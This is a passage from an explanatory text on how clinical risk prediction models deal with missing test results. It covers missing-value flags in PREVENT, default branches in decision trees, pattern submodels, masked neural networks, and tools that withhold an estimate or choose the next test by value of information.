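Interactions are also needed when inputs are correlated, even if doctors choose whom to test at random. In the earlier blood pressure example, the expected pressure rose by 0.8 for each year of age. Suppose each unit of pressure adds 0.02 to the log-odds. When the pressure is known, the formula includes that effect directly. When it is missing, age is the best remaining predictor of it, so each year of age should add an extra 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 to the log-odds. A flag without an interaction gives a 35-year-old and a 75-year-old the same adjustment, which is too high for the younger patient and too low for the older one. Combining the flag with regression imputation solves this particular problem, because the filled-in pressure rises with age.

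Ten optional inputs need ten flags. Letting each flag change the weights of the other nine inputs adds 90 more terms, many of which depend on combinations that few patients have. Developers often include only the flags.

### The flags inside PREVENT

PREVENT, the set of American cardiovascular equations that Hong's team tested with filled-in medians, also has its own flags for missing results. Every version requires age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney filtration rate, diabetes and smoking status, and whether the patient takes certain drugs. Three more inputs are optional: the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, which measures protein leaking through the kidneys; HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months; and the Social Deprivation Index, which measures deprivation in the patient's neighbourhood.

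The base version uses none of the optional inputs, three add-on versions use one each, and the full version uses all three. In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2023) found that adding all three raised the C-statistic, a measure of ranking, by only 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. Predictions improved mostly for people with abnormal results. Among those with more than 300 mg/g of albumin in their urine, adding the albumin test improved calibration from 1.39 to 1.05 on a measure whose ideal value is 1.

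*An Implementation of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations* (Mayer, 2025) documents a software package that chooses the version automatically. It uses the base version when no optional input is available, the matching add-on when one is, and the full version when two or three are. The flags therefore affect the estimate only when exactly two of the three inputs are available. Used this way, PREVENT estimates different kinds of risk for different people. The base version does not account for whether the optional results exist, so in effect it estimates the missingness-unconditional risk, while the full version estimates the missingness-conditional risk.

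In the full version, each optional input contributes either its own term or, if it is missing, a constant. MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, reproduces the coefficients. For a woman without diabetes, the two laboratory terms in the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, are:

urine albumin: 0.1646 × ln(result) if measured, 0.0198 if missing

HbA1c: 0.1413 × (result − 5.3) if measured, −0.0032 if missing

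The published R function *Calculate AHA PREVENT Risk (full model)* subtracts 5.3 from HbA1c, but the formula that MDCalc prints does not. The coefficients support the function. For women, the base version and the HbA1c add-on have almost identical constants (−3.308 and −3.306), which makes sense if an HbA1c of 5.3% adds nothing. Without the subtraction, an ordinary HbA1c of 5.3% would more than double a healthy woman's odds.

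Because urine albumin enters as a logarithm, the value equivalent to a blank is exp(g/b). For HbA1c it is 5.3 + g/b. The coefficients give the following:

| Full version, ten-year risk | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Urine albumin: weight | 0.1646 | 0.1773 |
| Urine albumin: constant if missing | 0.0198 | 0.1096 |
| **A blank counts as** | **1.1 mg/g** | **1.9 mg/g** |
| HbA1c: weight without diabetes | 0.1413 | 0.1048 |
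| HbA1c: weight with diabetes | 0.1299 | 0.1166 |
| HbA1c: constant if missing | −0.0032 | −0.0230 |
| **A blank counts as** | **5.3%** | **5.1%** |

The equivalent values for urine albumin are very low. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 mg/g to represent a normal to mildly increased result. A patient with no urine test gets a lower predicted risk than an otherwise identical patient with a result of 15 mg/g, so the score can rise when an unremarkable result is added.

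The constant may be reassuring because doctors tend to order the test for people whose kidneys they are worried about, so those without a result may be healthier than their other results suggest. But Krishnan and colleagues also note that doctors substantially underuse the urine test even when guidelines call for it. A patient whose doctor overlooked the test gets the same constant as one who did not need it. The data behind the equations also came from both population studies and clinical records, and in a population study a result may be missing because the researchers did not collect it. The constant therefore averages over people whose results are missing for all these reasons.

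The constant for a missing deprivation index is less striking. For women it is 0.180, between 0.136 for neighbourhoods in the middle of the scale and 0.226 for the most deprived ones. For men it also falls between the values for those two groups. The model therefore scores patients with an unknown address as if they lived in a somewhat deprived neighbourhood.

For HbA1c, the equivalent value looks reasonable for people without diabetes but not for those with it. A person with diabetes typically has an HbA1c of 6.5% or more unless treatment has lowered it. But the full version has no interaction between diabetes and missing HbA1c, so it treats a missing value as 5.3% for women and 5.1% for men, whether or not they have diabetes. Including HbA1c also shrinks the diabetes term, because HbA1c accounts for some of the same risk. For a 55-year-old woman, diabetes adds 0.805 to the log-odds in the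 add-on version with urine albumin alone, but only 0.497 in the full version. If her HbA1c is missing, the full version leaves out most of that difference.

To restore it, a missing HbA1c would have to add about 0.31 for women with diabetes, which corresponds to an HbA1c of 5.3 + 0.31/0.13 = 7.7%. The same calculation for men gives 7.4%. Both are believable values for someone with diabetes. People with diabetes who have no HbA1c on record may really be at lower risk, but a shared constant is poor evidence of that, because it is probably determined mostly by people without diabetes, who are far more numerous. Fitting a second constant for people with diabetes would have tested this.

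### How decision trees handle a blank

Tree-based models can find such interactions automatically. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors in the earlier ones. A tree divides patients by a series of questions, such as whether HbA1c is above 6.5%. The tree cannot apply that question to a patient with no HbA1c result, so it needs a default branch.

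XGBoost learns from the training data which branch patients with a missing value should follow by default. For each candidate question, it sends all of these patients down one branch and measures how well the split fits the outcomes, then does the same with the other branch. It stores the better direction with the question, so a new patient missing that value follows the same path. The modeller doesn't have to choose a fill-in value or add a flag.

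In the thousand-patient example, the tree first splits patients by whether their test was positive. If the 600 untested patients join the negatives, the risk is 5% in the negative branch and 50% in the positive branch. If they join the positives, the risks are 2% and 17%. One way to compare the two options is to add up the squared differences between each patient's outcome (1 or 0) and the risk in their branch. The total is 88 in the first case and 117 in the second, so the tree sends untested patients to the negative branch, which gives the lower total. XGBoost uses a related measure.

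At this point the tree predicts 5% for both untested patients and those who tested negative, which is no better than filling in "negative". It needs a second split, between missing and recorded values, to predict 6% for untested patients and 2% for those who tested negative. That split lowers the total only from 88.0 to 87.8. Developers often prevent splits that bring little improvement, to avoid fitting noise, and such a limit could leave the two groups merged even though the tree handles missing values natively.

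The default can differ from question to question. A tree that has already separated people with diabetes from everyone else can send a missing HbA1c towards the high values in the first group and towards the low values in the second. The single constant in PREVENT cannot do this. But a boosted model may contain hundreds of trees with thousands of defaults, so a simple division like g/b cannot show what a blank is equivalent to. If a test was never missing in the training data, the software still assigns blanks a default direction, but that direction is not based on any patient's outcome.

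### When flags help and when they harm

Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, simulated the effects of adding flags to logistic regressions. Their simulated patients had two moderately correlated inputs. One input was missing for 10% to 75% of patients, and 10% of patients had the outcome. They generated 864 kinds of dataset, each 200 times, with 5,000 records for developing the model and 5,000 for testing it. They filled in the missing values by regression or multiple imputation and fitted the model with and without a flag.

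Values went missing by pure chance, because of the other input, because of the missing value itself, or because of the outcome. Since nobody yet knows the outcome, the last case stands for something unrecorded that affects both the outcome and whether the value is missing, such as how ill the patient looks to the doctor.

When the finished model could accept missing values, the flag usually changed little unless missingness depended on the outcome. In that case, the flag improved both the C-statistic and overall accuracy, and the model did better than one built and tested on complete data. Albu and colleagues' random forest benefited from such missing values in the same way.

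The same flag made predictions worse when the finished model required complete data. If everyone has a result, m is always 0, so every patient's risk comes from a + bz, which the model fitted to patients with a recorded value. In the simulation, those patients had a lower risk than patients with the same inputs but no recorded value, so the average predicted risk across all patients was too low.

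The Bordeaux trauma records show roughly how large this error could be. Severe injuries occurred in 18% of patients with a recorded oxygen input and in 22% of all patients. Suppose the hospital made recording compulsory and the input did not account for the difference. A model with a flag would then predict an average risk of severe injury of 18%, when the true figure was 22%.

In the thousand-patient clinic, by contrast, the flag would do no harm if doctors began to test everyone, because each result carries the same risk in tested and untested patients. But a developer cannot tell which situation applies. The 36 cases among untested patients could mean that many of these patients would have tested positive, or that few would have and something the test does not detect raised their risk.

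Sisk and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide first whether the tool will accept missing results. If it will, a flag may help slightly when missingness depends on the missing value or the outcome, and in their simulations it did no harm when missingness depended on neither. If the tool will require complete data and missingness in the development data may depend on the outcome, they advise against flags.

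The simulation also included an interaction that gave filled-in values a different weight from measured ones. This interaction made predictions too extreme when regression imputation was used and missingness depended on the outcome. Only one input could be missing, so the simulation did not test whether many missing-value flags might cause overfitting.

### Flags in a hospital infection model

A study of naturally missing data found a more consistent advantage. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) predicted bloodstream infections linked to central lines, which are catheters placed in large veins. The data came from 30,862 periods of catheter use at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, in 2012 and 2013. An infection followed in 970 of them (3.1%). Each day the model used 21 inputs, including laboratory results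 and vital signs, to estimate the risk of infection over the next seven days.

The researchers flagged missing results, put a fixed value in each gap, and compared this method with several forms of imputation. They randomly divided the hospital admissions into training and validation sets 100 times and averaged the results. At its best time point, the flag model reached an AUC of 0.782. Filling in the median or most common value reached 0.776, and regression imputation reached 0.768. The flag method also had the best overall accuracy at every daily time point reported and the shortest data preparation time.

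Adding flags to the other methods improved all of them and narrowed the differences between them. The highest AUC, 0.783, came from combining flags with an imputer that used each patient's earlier measurements, but this was only 0.001 higher than flags alone.

A record of who had been measured improved the predictions even though the missing values could be estimated reasonably well. For most inputs, the random-forest imputer had less than half the squared error of filling in the mean. Gao and colleagues suggest that patients with more gaps may be healthier, since nurses and doctors often record nothing when a check finds nothing wrong.

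An advantage of 0.006 in AUC over the median is small, and the conditions of the comparison favoured flags. The training and validation patients came from the same hospital in the same two years, so staff had the same reasons for leaving tests out in both groups. One of the 21 inputs was a test for ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The hospital rarely ordered this test after 2017, so its flag would now be 1 for almost every patient.

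## Third view: use a separate model for each set of results

A developer can fit a separate formula for each set of available results, using only data from people with that set, instead of adjusting one formula with a flag. Statisticians call each of these formulas a pattern submodel. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, argue that a set of these submodels gives the best predictions regardless of why results are missing.

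### How pattern submodels work

The developer first sorts the development patients by missingness pattern. Everyone in a group lacks the same inputs, so the developer deletes those columns and fits an ordinary model to the rest. When a new patient arrives, the software checks which inputs are present and uses the matching model, without filling anything in. With two optional tests, x₁ and x₂, there are four sums:

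- Both results present: a₁ + b₁x₁ + c₁x₂
- Only x₁ present: a₂ + b₂x₁
- Only x₂ present: a₃ + c₃x₂
- Neither present: a₄

Each submodel can have its own weights. If only one test is optional, the result is the same as a regression in which that test's flag interacts with every other input. With several optional tests, submodels are more flexible than the usual flags, because a missing test can affect the prediction differently when it is the only one missing than when three others are missing too.

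The argument that this is optimal takes one line. Let the loss be a penalty for inaccurate predictions, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. The average loss is then a weighted sum over the missingness patterns m:

average loss = Σ Pr(M = m) × (average loss among patients with pattern m)

Each submodel affects only its own term, so minimizing each term minimizes the total. The argument doesn't depend on why results are missing, so it holds even when they are missing not at random. Each submodel estimates the missingness-conditional risk for its own pattern.

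The proof compares ways of handling missing results within one type of model, such as logistic regression, and it assumes enough patients to fit each submodel well. It also doesn't cover the AUC, which compares patients across patterns. In the thousand-patient example, the AUC is 0.81 among tested patients and 0.5 among untested patients, who all get the same predicted risk, 6%. The overall AUC is still 0.82, because most pairs include at least one untested patient, and patients with a positive result rank above untested patients. A submodel with too high a constant would rank its whole group too high, even if it ranked the patients within that group perfectly.

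### Too many models and too few patients

With k optional tests, there are 2ᵏ patterns of available results, and so up to 2ᵏ submodels. A single logistic regression with ten optional inputs has 11 numbers to estimate. The full set of 1,024 submodels has 6,144, because each model has a constant and each input has a weight in the 512 models that include it.

In practice, most patterns never occur. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume tested the method on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients from the American study SUPPORT. They used ten measurements, such as heart rate, albumin and blood oxygen, to predict a score of how disturbed a patient's body functions were. Only 3,842 patients had all ten measurements, but the gaps fell into just 23 of the 1,024 possible patterns.

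On these data, pattern submodels predicted the score about as well as multiple imputation did. The researchers then made the missing values informative by adding 25 points to the 0-to-100 score of every patient without a blood oxygen measurement. After this change, the submodels had about half the prediction error of multiple imputation. This shows how much the method can help when missing values are strongly related to the outcome, but the researchers had created that relationship themselves. In the original records, the submodels' main advantage was that they were easier to run.

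Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume did not fit a separate submodel for patterns with 22 patients or fewer. That limit is low for diagnosis. If 6% of patients have the disease, a group of 23 contains one or two cases, which is too few to estimate even one weight reliably.

When too few patients had a particular pattern of available results, they used a complete-case submodel instead. It uses the same inputs, but the developer fits it to everyone who has those inputs, including people who also have other results. For example, the developer can fit a submodel without albumin to patients whose albumin is known by ignoring that column. This provides far more data, but the model no longer describes only the patients who lack albumin.

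Another remedy is to share information across patterns. The developer fills in the missing inputs, fits one set of shared weights, and lets each flag shift those weights. A penalty shrinks the shifts towards zero unless the data strongly support them, so common patterns can have distinctive weights while rare ones stay close to the shared formula. Filling in the values first accounts for correlations between inputs, such as the one between age and blood pressure in the earlier example.

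A developer can also fit separate models only for missing values in the most important inputs, or store the development data and fit a submodel whenever a new pattern of missing results appears. The second option brings back the problem of keeping patients' records wherever the tool runs.

### Three models "without the test"

A developer may write that a tool uses "the model without the test" when a result is missing. This is ambiguous unless the developer also states which patients they used to fit that model. In the thousand-patient example, the test is the only input, so a model without it gives everyone the same risk, which is the share of diseased patients in the group used to fit it.

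| Patients used to fit the model | Risk | Whose risk it is |
|---|---|---|
| The 600 untested patients | 6% | A patient the doctor chose not to test |
| All 1,000 patients | 14% | A patient about whom nothing is known, including whether the doctor ordered the test |
| The 400 tested patients, with the result deleted | 26% | A patient the doctor chose to test, whose result is unknown |

The first model is a pattern submodel and gives the missingness-conditional risk. The model fitted to everyone gives the missingness-unconditional risk. The third figure is far too high for an untested patient but right for one whose result is pending or lost, because the doctor has already decided the test was worth doing.

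A developer can produce the 26% model by accident. Researchers often exclude patients with incomplete records before fitting one model with the test and another without it. Both models then describe only patients whom doctors chose to test, but the tool will use the second model for patients whom doctors did not test.

Complete-case submodels can mix these targets when several tests are optional. For a patient with test A but not test B, the developer fits the submodel to everyone who has test A, whether or not they also have test B. The estimate therefore accounts for the fact that a doctor ordered A, but not for the fact that nobody ordered B.

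### A shortcut for published equations

Most hospitals that adopt a published equation don't have the data behind it, so they can't fit submodels from scratch. Sun and colleagues derive the submodels from the published weights instead. The hospital needs local records containing all the inputs, but not those patients' outcomes.

Let W be the table of available inputs, including a column of ones for the constant, and V the table of missing ones. The published weights are β_W and β_V. The weights for a patient who lacks the inputs in V are:

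new weights = β_W + (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(Vβ_V)

The last term is a correction. For each local patient, the hospital calculates how much the inputs in V contribute to the risk sum, then uses linear regression to predict that contribution from the inputs in W. It adds the resulting coefficients to the published weights.

In the blood pressure example, the correction adds 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 to the weight of age and 0.02 × (130 − 0.8 × 50) = 1.8 to the constant. For a 70-year-old, this adds up to 1.8 + 70 × 0.016 = 2.92. Filling in the expected pressure of 146 also gives 146 × 0.02 = 2.92. The shortcut is therefore linear imputation done in advance, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. It is practical because hospital software only has to look up a list of weights and add.

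The shortcut also has the weaknesses of imputation. If the clinic with 1,000 patients uses its 400 tested patients as the local records, the shortcut gives an untested patient the same 12.5% as entering the average result did. That figure matches none of the three models in the table.

Sun and colleagues developed the shortcut for STRATIFY, a 13-input model that identifies emergency patients with acute heart failure who can safely go home. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, 1,434 of 3,970 such patients (36%) lacked at least one input. Nine of the inputs could be missing, and the team prepared 129 submodels, one for every combination of one, two or three missing inputs.

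They then chose which submodels to use, mainly by checking whether the patients each one placed at lowest risk stayed free of serious events at least as often as those the full model placed at lowest risk. They also rejected a submodel if adding one of its missing results would lead to a pattern whose submodel had failed, because a patient could then lose their score when a new result arrived. Eighty submodels passed, enough to score 864 of the 1,434 patients. The largest excluded group was the 286 patients who lacked only troponin and BNP, two blood markers of heart strain or damage.

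The choice of those 80 is uncertain. The team tested the submodels on 794 patients, so the lowest-risk 5% contained only about 40 people. Even the full model ranked patients poorly, with a C-index of 0.62.

### A prostate calculator with 1,024 models

The Prostate Biopsy Collaborative Group, which pools data from hospitals in North America and Europe, has put a complete set of submodels online. Its calculator estimates the chance that a biopsy will find clinically significant prostate cancer, defined by how abnormal the cells look under a microscope. The user must enter the patient's age and level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate. Ten more inputs are optional: the result of a rectal examination, prostate volume, an earlier negative biopsy, earlier PSA screening, use of one class of prostate drug, African ancestry, Hispanic ethnicity, and three kinds of family history.

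The group had 12,703 biopsies from ten cohorts, and 28% of them found significant cancer. Some cohorts had never collected some of the inputs, so whether a value was missing often depended on the hospital. The researchers compared six methods:

- Fit a logistic regression to everyone who has the inputs that the user entered (the complete-case submodel described above).
- Do the same, but let an automatic procedure choose the inputs and interactions.
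- Fit a model in each cohort and average the predictions.
- Turn every input into categories and add a "missing" category.
- Add missing-value flags.
- Use multiple imputation to develop the model, and enter average values for the user's missing inputs.

They tested all six methods on 5,540 biopsies from another European cohort, where 32% found significant cancer. The complete-case submodels came closest, with an average prediction of about 29%, compared with 36% for flags and about 19% for imputation. The methods ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs from 0.754 to 0.774. Flags had the highest AUC, and the complete-case submodels had an AUC of 0.757.

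The evidence that complete-case submodels perform best is mixed. When the researchers left out each of the ten development cohorts in turn and predicted its results from the other nine, these submodels had the largest typical calibration error of the six methods, though it was only 2.6 percentage points. The evidence in their favor therefore comes mainly from one external cohort. The imputation method was also at a disadvantage, because it used the biopsy outcome to fill gaps during development but only simple averages for new patients.

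The flags did show a danger of pooling data from different hospitals. The flag for a missing prostate volume lowered a patient's predicted chance of significant cancer to almost zero. No biological explanation is plausible, and the researchers attributed the effect to differences between cohorts.

The online calculator contains a model for each of the 1,024 patterns. The smallest uses only PSA and age and is based on all 12,703 biopsies. The largest uses all 12 inputs, which were available for only 1,334 biopsies from three cohorts. A user who adds a result therefore changes the reference population as well as the inputs, so the predicted risk can change even if the new result is unremarkable.

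Prostate volume was the most useful optional input. In the external cohort, adding it to the six inputs of the group's earlier calculator raised the AUC from 0.669 to 0.756. But measuring it requires an invasive procedure that doctors don't routinely perform before a biopsy, so many users will lack this measurement.

### Kidney equations with and without urine albumin

Many tools offer only a few versions. PREVENT's software selects one of five, and the Heart Age tool, a cardiovascular calculator, has six algorithms. The kidney failure risk equation, a prognostic tool for people with chronic kidney disease, has a three-variable form that uses age, sex and estimated kidney filtration rate. Its four-variable form adds the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio. British guidelines recommend this form and advise referring patients to a specialist when their five-year risk exceeds 5%.

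The extra test is often missing. In *Developing a new albuminuria-free risk prediction equation for kidney failure* (Cleary, Prieto Merino and colleagues, 2026), only 23% of 116,158 people with moderate to severe chronic kidney disease in the Stockholm region had a recent urine albumin result. The researchers built an equation from information that was nearly always on record, including filtration rate, age, sex, diabetes and certain blood pressure drugs. Doctors prescribe those drugs to people with albumin in their urine, so a prescription partly stands in for the missing test.

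In a later group of patients, the new equation had a C-statistic of 0.944. Among patients with a urine albumin result, its C-statistic was 0.926, compared with 0.950 for the older four-variable equation. But the older equation was badly calibrated in Stockholm, where about twice as many patients started dialysis or received a transplant as it predicted. A hospital there would have to recalibrate it before relying on the 5% threshold.

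Cleary and colleagues fitted the new equation to tested and untested patients together, and the equation tended to underestimate risk in patients with a urine albumin result and overestimate it in those without one. The 14% model in the clinic example errs in the same way. They suggest that something outside their data affects both the decision to test and the risk of kidney failure. A pattern submodel fitted only to the untested 77% would correct the average error in that group, as long as doctors kept choosing whom to test in the same way.

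Cleary and colleagues suggest falling back on the three-variable form when some of the new equation's inputs are missing. That form performed well in Stockholm, though less well than the new equation.

### Cancer models with an optional blood test

ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours, comes in two versions. One includes CA125, a blood protein often raised in ovarian cancer, and the other leaves it out. Both use age, the type of hospital and six ultrasound findings. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 47 studies covering 17,007 tumours. The AUC for separating benign from malignant tumours was 0.93 both with and without CA125. In studies at low risk of bias, it was 0.93 with CA125 and 0.91 without.

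ADNEX also estimates which type of malignancy a tumour is, such as an early cancer or one that has spread from elsewhere, and the version with CA125 distinguished these types better. Barreñada and colleagues conclude that the version without CA125 is good enough for deciding whether to refer a woman to a cancer centre, but that doctors planning treatment for a suspected cancer should use CA125.

In practice, a clinic would use the version of ADNEX with CA125 when that result was available and the version without it when it wasn't. Only three of the 47 studies tested ADNEX that way. Many others left out patients with incomplete data without explaining why, so the pooled figures provide little information about the women for whom an optional input matters most.

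QCancer is a set of British models that estimate the chance of an undiagnosed cancer. Its successors also come in two versions. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland developed them using the records of 7.46 million adults in England (*Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, 2025). Model A uses symptoms, medical history and personal characteristics. Model B adds common blood tests (a full blood count and liver function tests).

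| C-statistic in the English validation group | Model A (no blood tests) | Model B (with blood tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cancer, women | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| Any cancer, men | 0.874 | 0.876 |
| Bowel cancer, women | 0.876 | 0.884 |
| Liver cancer, women | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| Liver cancer, men | 0.892 | 0.903 |

Blood tests helped most with liver cancer, which makes sense because they included liver function tests. They made almost no difference to detecting cancer overall. At the 3% risk threshold that British guidelines use for urgent referral, each model identified 82.6% of men with cancer. Among women with cancer, Model A identified 77.4% and Model B 77.0%.

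These figures don't measure how much a blood test helps a patient who has one. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland used multiple imputation to fill in missing blood results both when they developed Model B and when they evaluated it, so its score averages over people with real results and people with imputed ones. A comparison limited to tested patients might show a larger benefit, but it would describe only the people doctors chose to test.

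### One neural network for every pattern

A single neural network can replace all the submodels. During training, the software repeatedly hides a random selection of each patient's inputs and has the network predict the outcome from the rest. The network also receives a mask, which lists the inputs that are present. This trains one set of weights on many different patterns of missing inputs, so predictions for rare patterns also use what the network learned from common ones.

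Developers hide results at random to make the network robust, but the share they hide also changes the risk it predicts for an untested patient. Suppose the clinic trains a network on all 1,000 patients and hides half of the 400 test results in each round. About 800 results are then blank. Of these, 600 belong to untested patients, 36 of whom have the disease, and 200 are hidden results, which include about 52 cases. If the mask marks both kinds of blank in the same way, the network learns a risk of 88/800 = 11%. Hiding no results would give 6%, and hiding all of them would give 14%.

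*SHIFT* (Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of random hiding in a model that predicts cancer survival from genetic data. Its model, SHIFT, is a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each input separately and learns how much weight to give each one in light of the others. A mask removes missing inputs from that calculation. In each round of training, the software hid up to half of a patient's inputs.

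The researchers trained the model on 470 people with a type of lung cancer, using 197 genetic inputs, and tested it on 102 patients from an American centre that had measured only 22 of those inputs. SHIFT reached a C-index of 0.570, compared with 0.555 without random hiding. A standard survival regression with average values in place of the 175 missing inputs also reached 0.570. When the regression used values from similar patients instead, its C-index fell to 0.496, no better than chance. Random hiding therefore matched the best simple imputation without requiring the researchers to choose an imputation method, but all these models ranked patients poorly.

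SHIFT can also learn from incomplete records. Adding the 102 American patients to the training data raised the C-index in a third group of 101 patients from 0.602 to 0.629 when the researchers averaged the predictions of five trained networks. The C-index did not improve when they averaged only the best three. With groups this small, the gain could be due to chance.

*AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (Xue, Kowshik and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that accepts whatever combination of medical history, cognitive tests, functional assessments and brain scans a patient has. The study used data from 51,269 people in nine datasets. The network distinguished normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia with an average AUC of 0.94 across the test data. The AUC was 0.91 in one outside dataset that lacked about 69% of the inputs in the main training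 data, and 0.68 in data from the Framingham Heart Study, which lacked 94%.

The network ran in both cases, but masking missing inputs can't supply the information they would have provided. The Framingham participants also came from the general community, and a panel had diagnosed them by its own rules, so missing inputs may not account for the whole drop. On both outside datasets, the network's AUC was 0.02 to 0.21 higher than that of CatBoost, a boosted decision tree method, depending on the diagnosis. On held-out patients from the main training source, the two performed about equally.

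*MEMOIR-VLM*, a 2026 model for Alzheimer's disease, extends this idea. It takes clinical data and two kinds of brain scan, and its mask lets one network handle all seven possible combinations of these inputs. It can also answer questions in ordinary language.

Flexible networks can also be misled by gaps that were already in the data. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, a 2026 review, warns that they may learn a hospital's referral habits instead of signs of disease, especially if only selected patients get every examination. If a memory clinic orders a scan only for people with suspected dementia, the mask alone can reveal that a patient was suspected of having it.

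## Fourth view: give no estimate until the test is done

Imputation, flags and submodels all let a tool produce a number for a patient with an incomplete record. A developer can instead make the test a required input, so that the software shows no risk estimate until somebody enters the result. In the thousand-patient clinic, the 600 untested patients would get no estimate.

One reason to refuse is that a tool's published accuracy often applies only to patients with complete data. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide*, dated April 2026, lists people with missing required values among those for whom the equations are "not validated". The researchers behind *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* tried to reduce missing data by studying only primary care patients and adding records from other health systems. They still excluded 339,715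 people with incomplete data, almost half of those eligible, and they warn that these people may differ systematically from the ones they studied. Their results can't tell a doctor how well PREVENT works with a guessed cholesterol value. (Hong and colleagues, who did test filled-in medians, concluded that hospitals can use the equations that way.)

The guide is more lenient about values outside the permitted range. A doctor may enter the nearest permitted value, knowing that the estimate may be too high or too low. This has some logic, because a doctor who enters a body mass index of 39.9 for a patient whose real figure is 45 at least knows that the input is too low, whereas she wouldn't know the direction of the error if she filled in a missing cholesterol result.

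Another argument for refusing is that seeing an estimate may discourage the doctor from ordering the test. If the clinic's doctors sent all 600 untested patients home because a 6% risk is below the referral threshold, they would miss 36 cases, including 25 that the test would have detected. But this argument depends on how doctors behave, and an estimate of 9% might well prompt a doctor to order the test.

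A refusal is also visible, whereas a risk based on a poor guess looks the same on the screen as one based on a laboratory result. A hospital can count refusals and see which clinics or groups of patients have the most, but it may need years of follow-up to discover that its ten-year risk estimates are wrong.

### A tool that requires one test and guesses another

Developers can require some inputs and fill in others. *Literature-informed ensemble machine learning for three-year diabetic kidney disease risk prediction* (Tourkmani, Al-Harbi and colleagues, 2025) describes NephraRisk, a web tool for research use. It estimates the chance that a person with type 2 diabetes will develop diabetic kidney disease, or that existing disease will progress, within three years. The data came from 18,742 patients in Saudi Arabia. HbA1c was missing at 38% of their visits and waist circumference at 44%. According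 to the tool's specification, users must enter HbA1c, but the tool fills in the median for a missing waist circumference.

The difference makes some sense, because by the researchers' measure HbA1c contributed 7.2% of the model's predictive power and waist circumference only 1.2%. But the model ranked patients about equally well among those with a recorded HbA1c (AUC 0.849) and when the researchers included everyone and filled in missing values (AUC 0.852). Its ranking of patients therefore gives little reason to insist on the test, though the two figures come from different groups and neither shows how far a filled-in value shifts one person's estimated risk.

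Requiring a result from users also doesn't make the development data complete. The NephraRisk team replaced missing HbA1c values with the median and added a flag for them, which was associated with a 12% higher rate of kidney disease. That is odd, because the team attributes the gaps to doctors testing well-controlled patients less often, and those patients should be at lower risk. If the website's model kept the flag, the model would use it alongside a compulsory input, which Sisk and colleagues advise against.

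The model includes inputs that the Saudi records did not contain at all. One is the severity of diabetic eye disease, for which the team generated values from published studies. This input ranked fourth in importance, ahead of HbA1c.

### Which test is worth waiting for

A refusal is more useful if it names the test the doctor should order next. The American Heart Association does something similar for PREVENT's optional inputs. Its guide recommends the urine albumin test for people with chronic kidney disease, diabetes or hypertension, and HbA1c for several groups, including people with diabetes, prediabetes or excess weight. These rules depend on the patient's diagnoses, not on whether the result could change treatment.

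Value of information measures how much a result would improve the decision:

value of information = expected harm of the best decision now − expected harm of the best decision after the result

The last term is an average over the possible results, because nobody knows yet which one will come back.

At the clinic's 10% threshold, referring and not referring should be equally good, which implies that missing one case is as bad as making nine unnecessary referrals. Let one unnecessary referral count as 1 unit of harm and one missed case as 9. For the 600 untested patients:

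- **Without the test:** the doctors send everyone home and miss 36 cases, so the harm is 36 × 9 = 324.
- **With the test:** they refer the 50 patients with a positive result, 25 of them unnecessarily, and send the other 550 home, missing 11 cases. The harm is 25 + 11 × 9 = 124.

The test saves 200 units, or 0.33 per patient. It is worth doing if its cost, discomfort and delay are together less than a third as bad as an unnecessary referral.

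Some tests have no value by this measure. Suppose a negative result would put a patient's risk at 1% and a positive result would put it at 8%. The doctor would send the patient home either way, so requiring the test would only delay the decision. A developer could therefore have the software withhold an estimate only when the value of the missing result outweighs the burden of getting it.

Calculating which test to do next requires the probability of each possible result, so the choice still depends on the same guess about the missing result as imputation does.

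### Software that chooses the next test

Many researchers use a simpler measure, expected information gain, which is how much a result should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, analyses a method that scores each test by its expected information gain minus a penalty for its price, then picks the test with the highest score. The method then updates the probabilities and repeats until no test scores above zero or the money runs out.

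Bingham tried the method on 202,971 hospital admissions with 21 possible conditions. Under a budget of $30 per patient, the chosen tests cost 6.6% of the Medicare price of all the tests. But the method's macro-F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect diagnosis, was only 0.18. Choosing one test at a time can also overlook a pair of tests that are informative only together.

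Information gain also ignores treatment thresholds. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, argue that a test is valuable when it moves the probability of disease across such a threshold. Their system, ACTMED, uses a language model to simulate plausible results for each test and estimate the probability of disease after each result. It then picks the test expected to shift the probability most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, if the current probability equals the average of the simulated ones, as it should, this measure equals expected information gain. ACTMED uses a threshold only to decide when to stop testing, and sets it at 50%, far above the 10% at which the clinic refers patients.

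With the stopping rule, ACTMED used an average of 1.0 to 2.7 tests per patient, depending on the disease, the language model and how strict the rule was. The researchers report that its accuracy was similar to or better than that of simpler methods that always used three tests. The datasets contained only about 1,000 patients in total.

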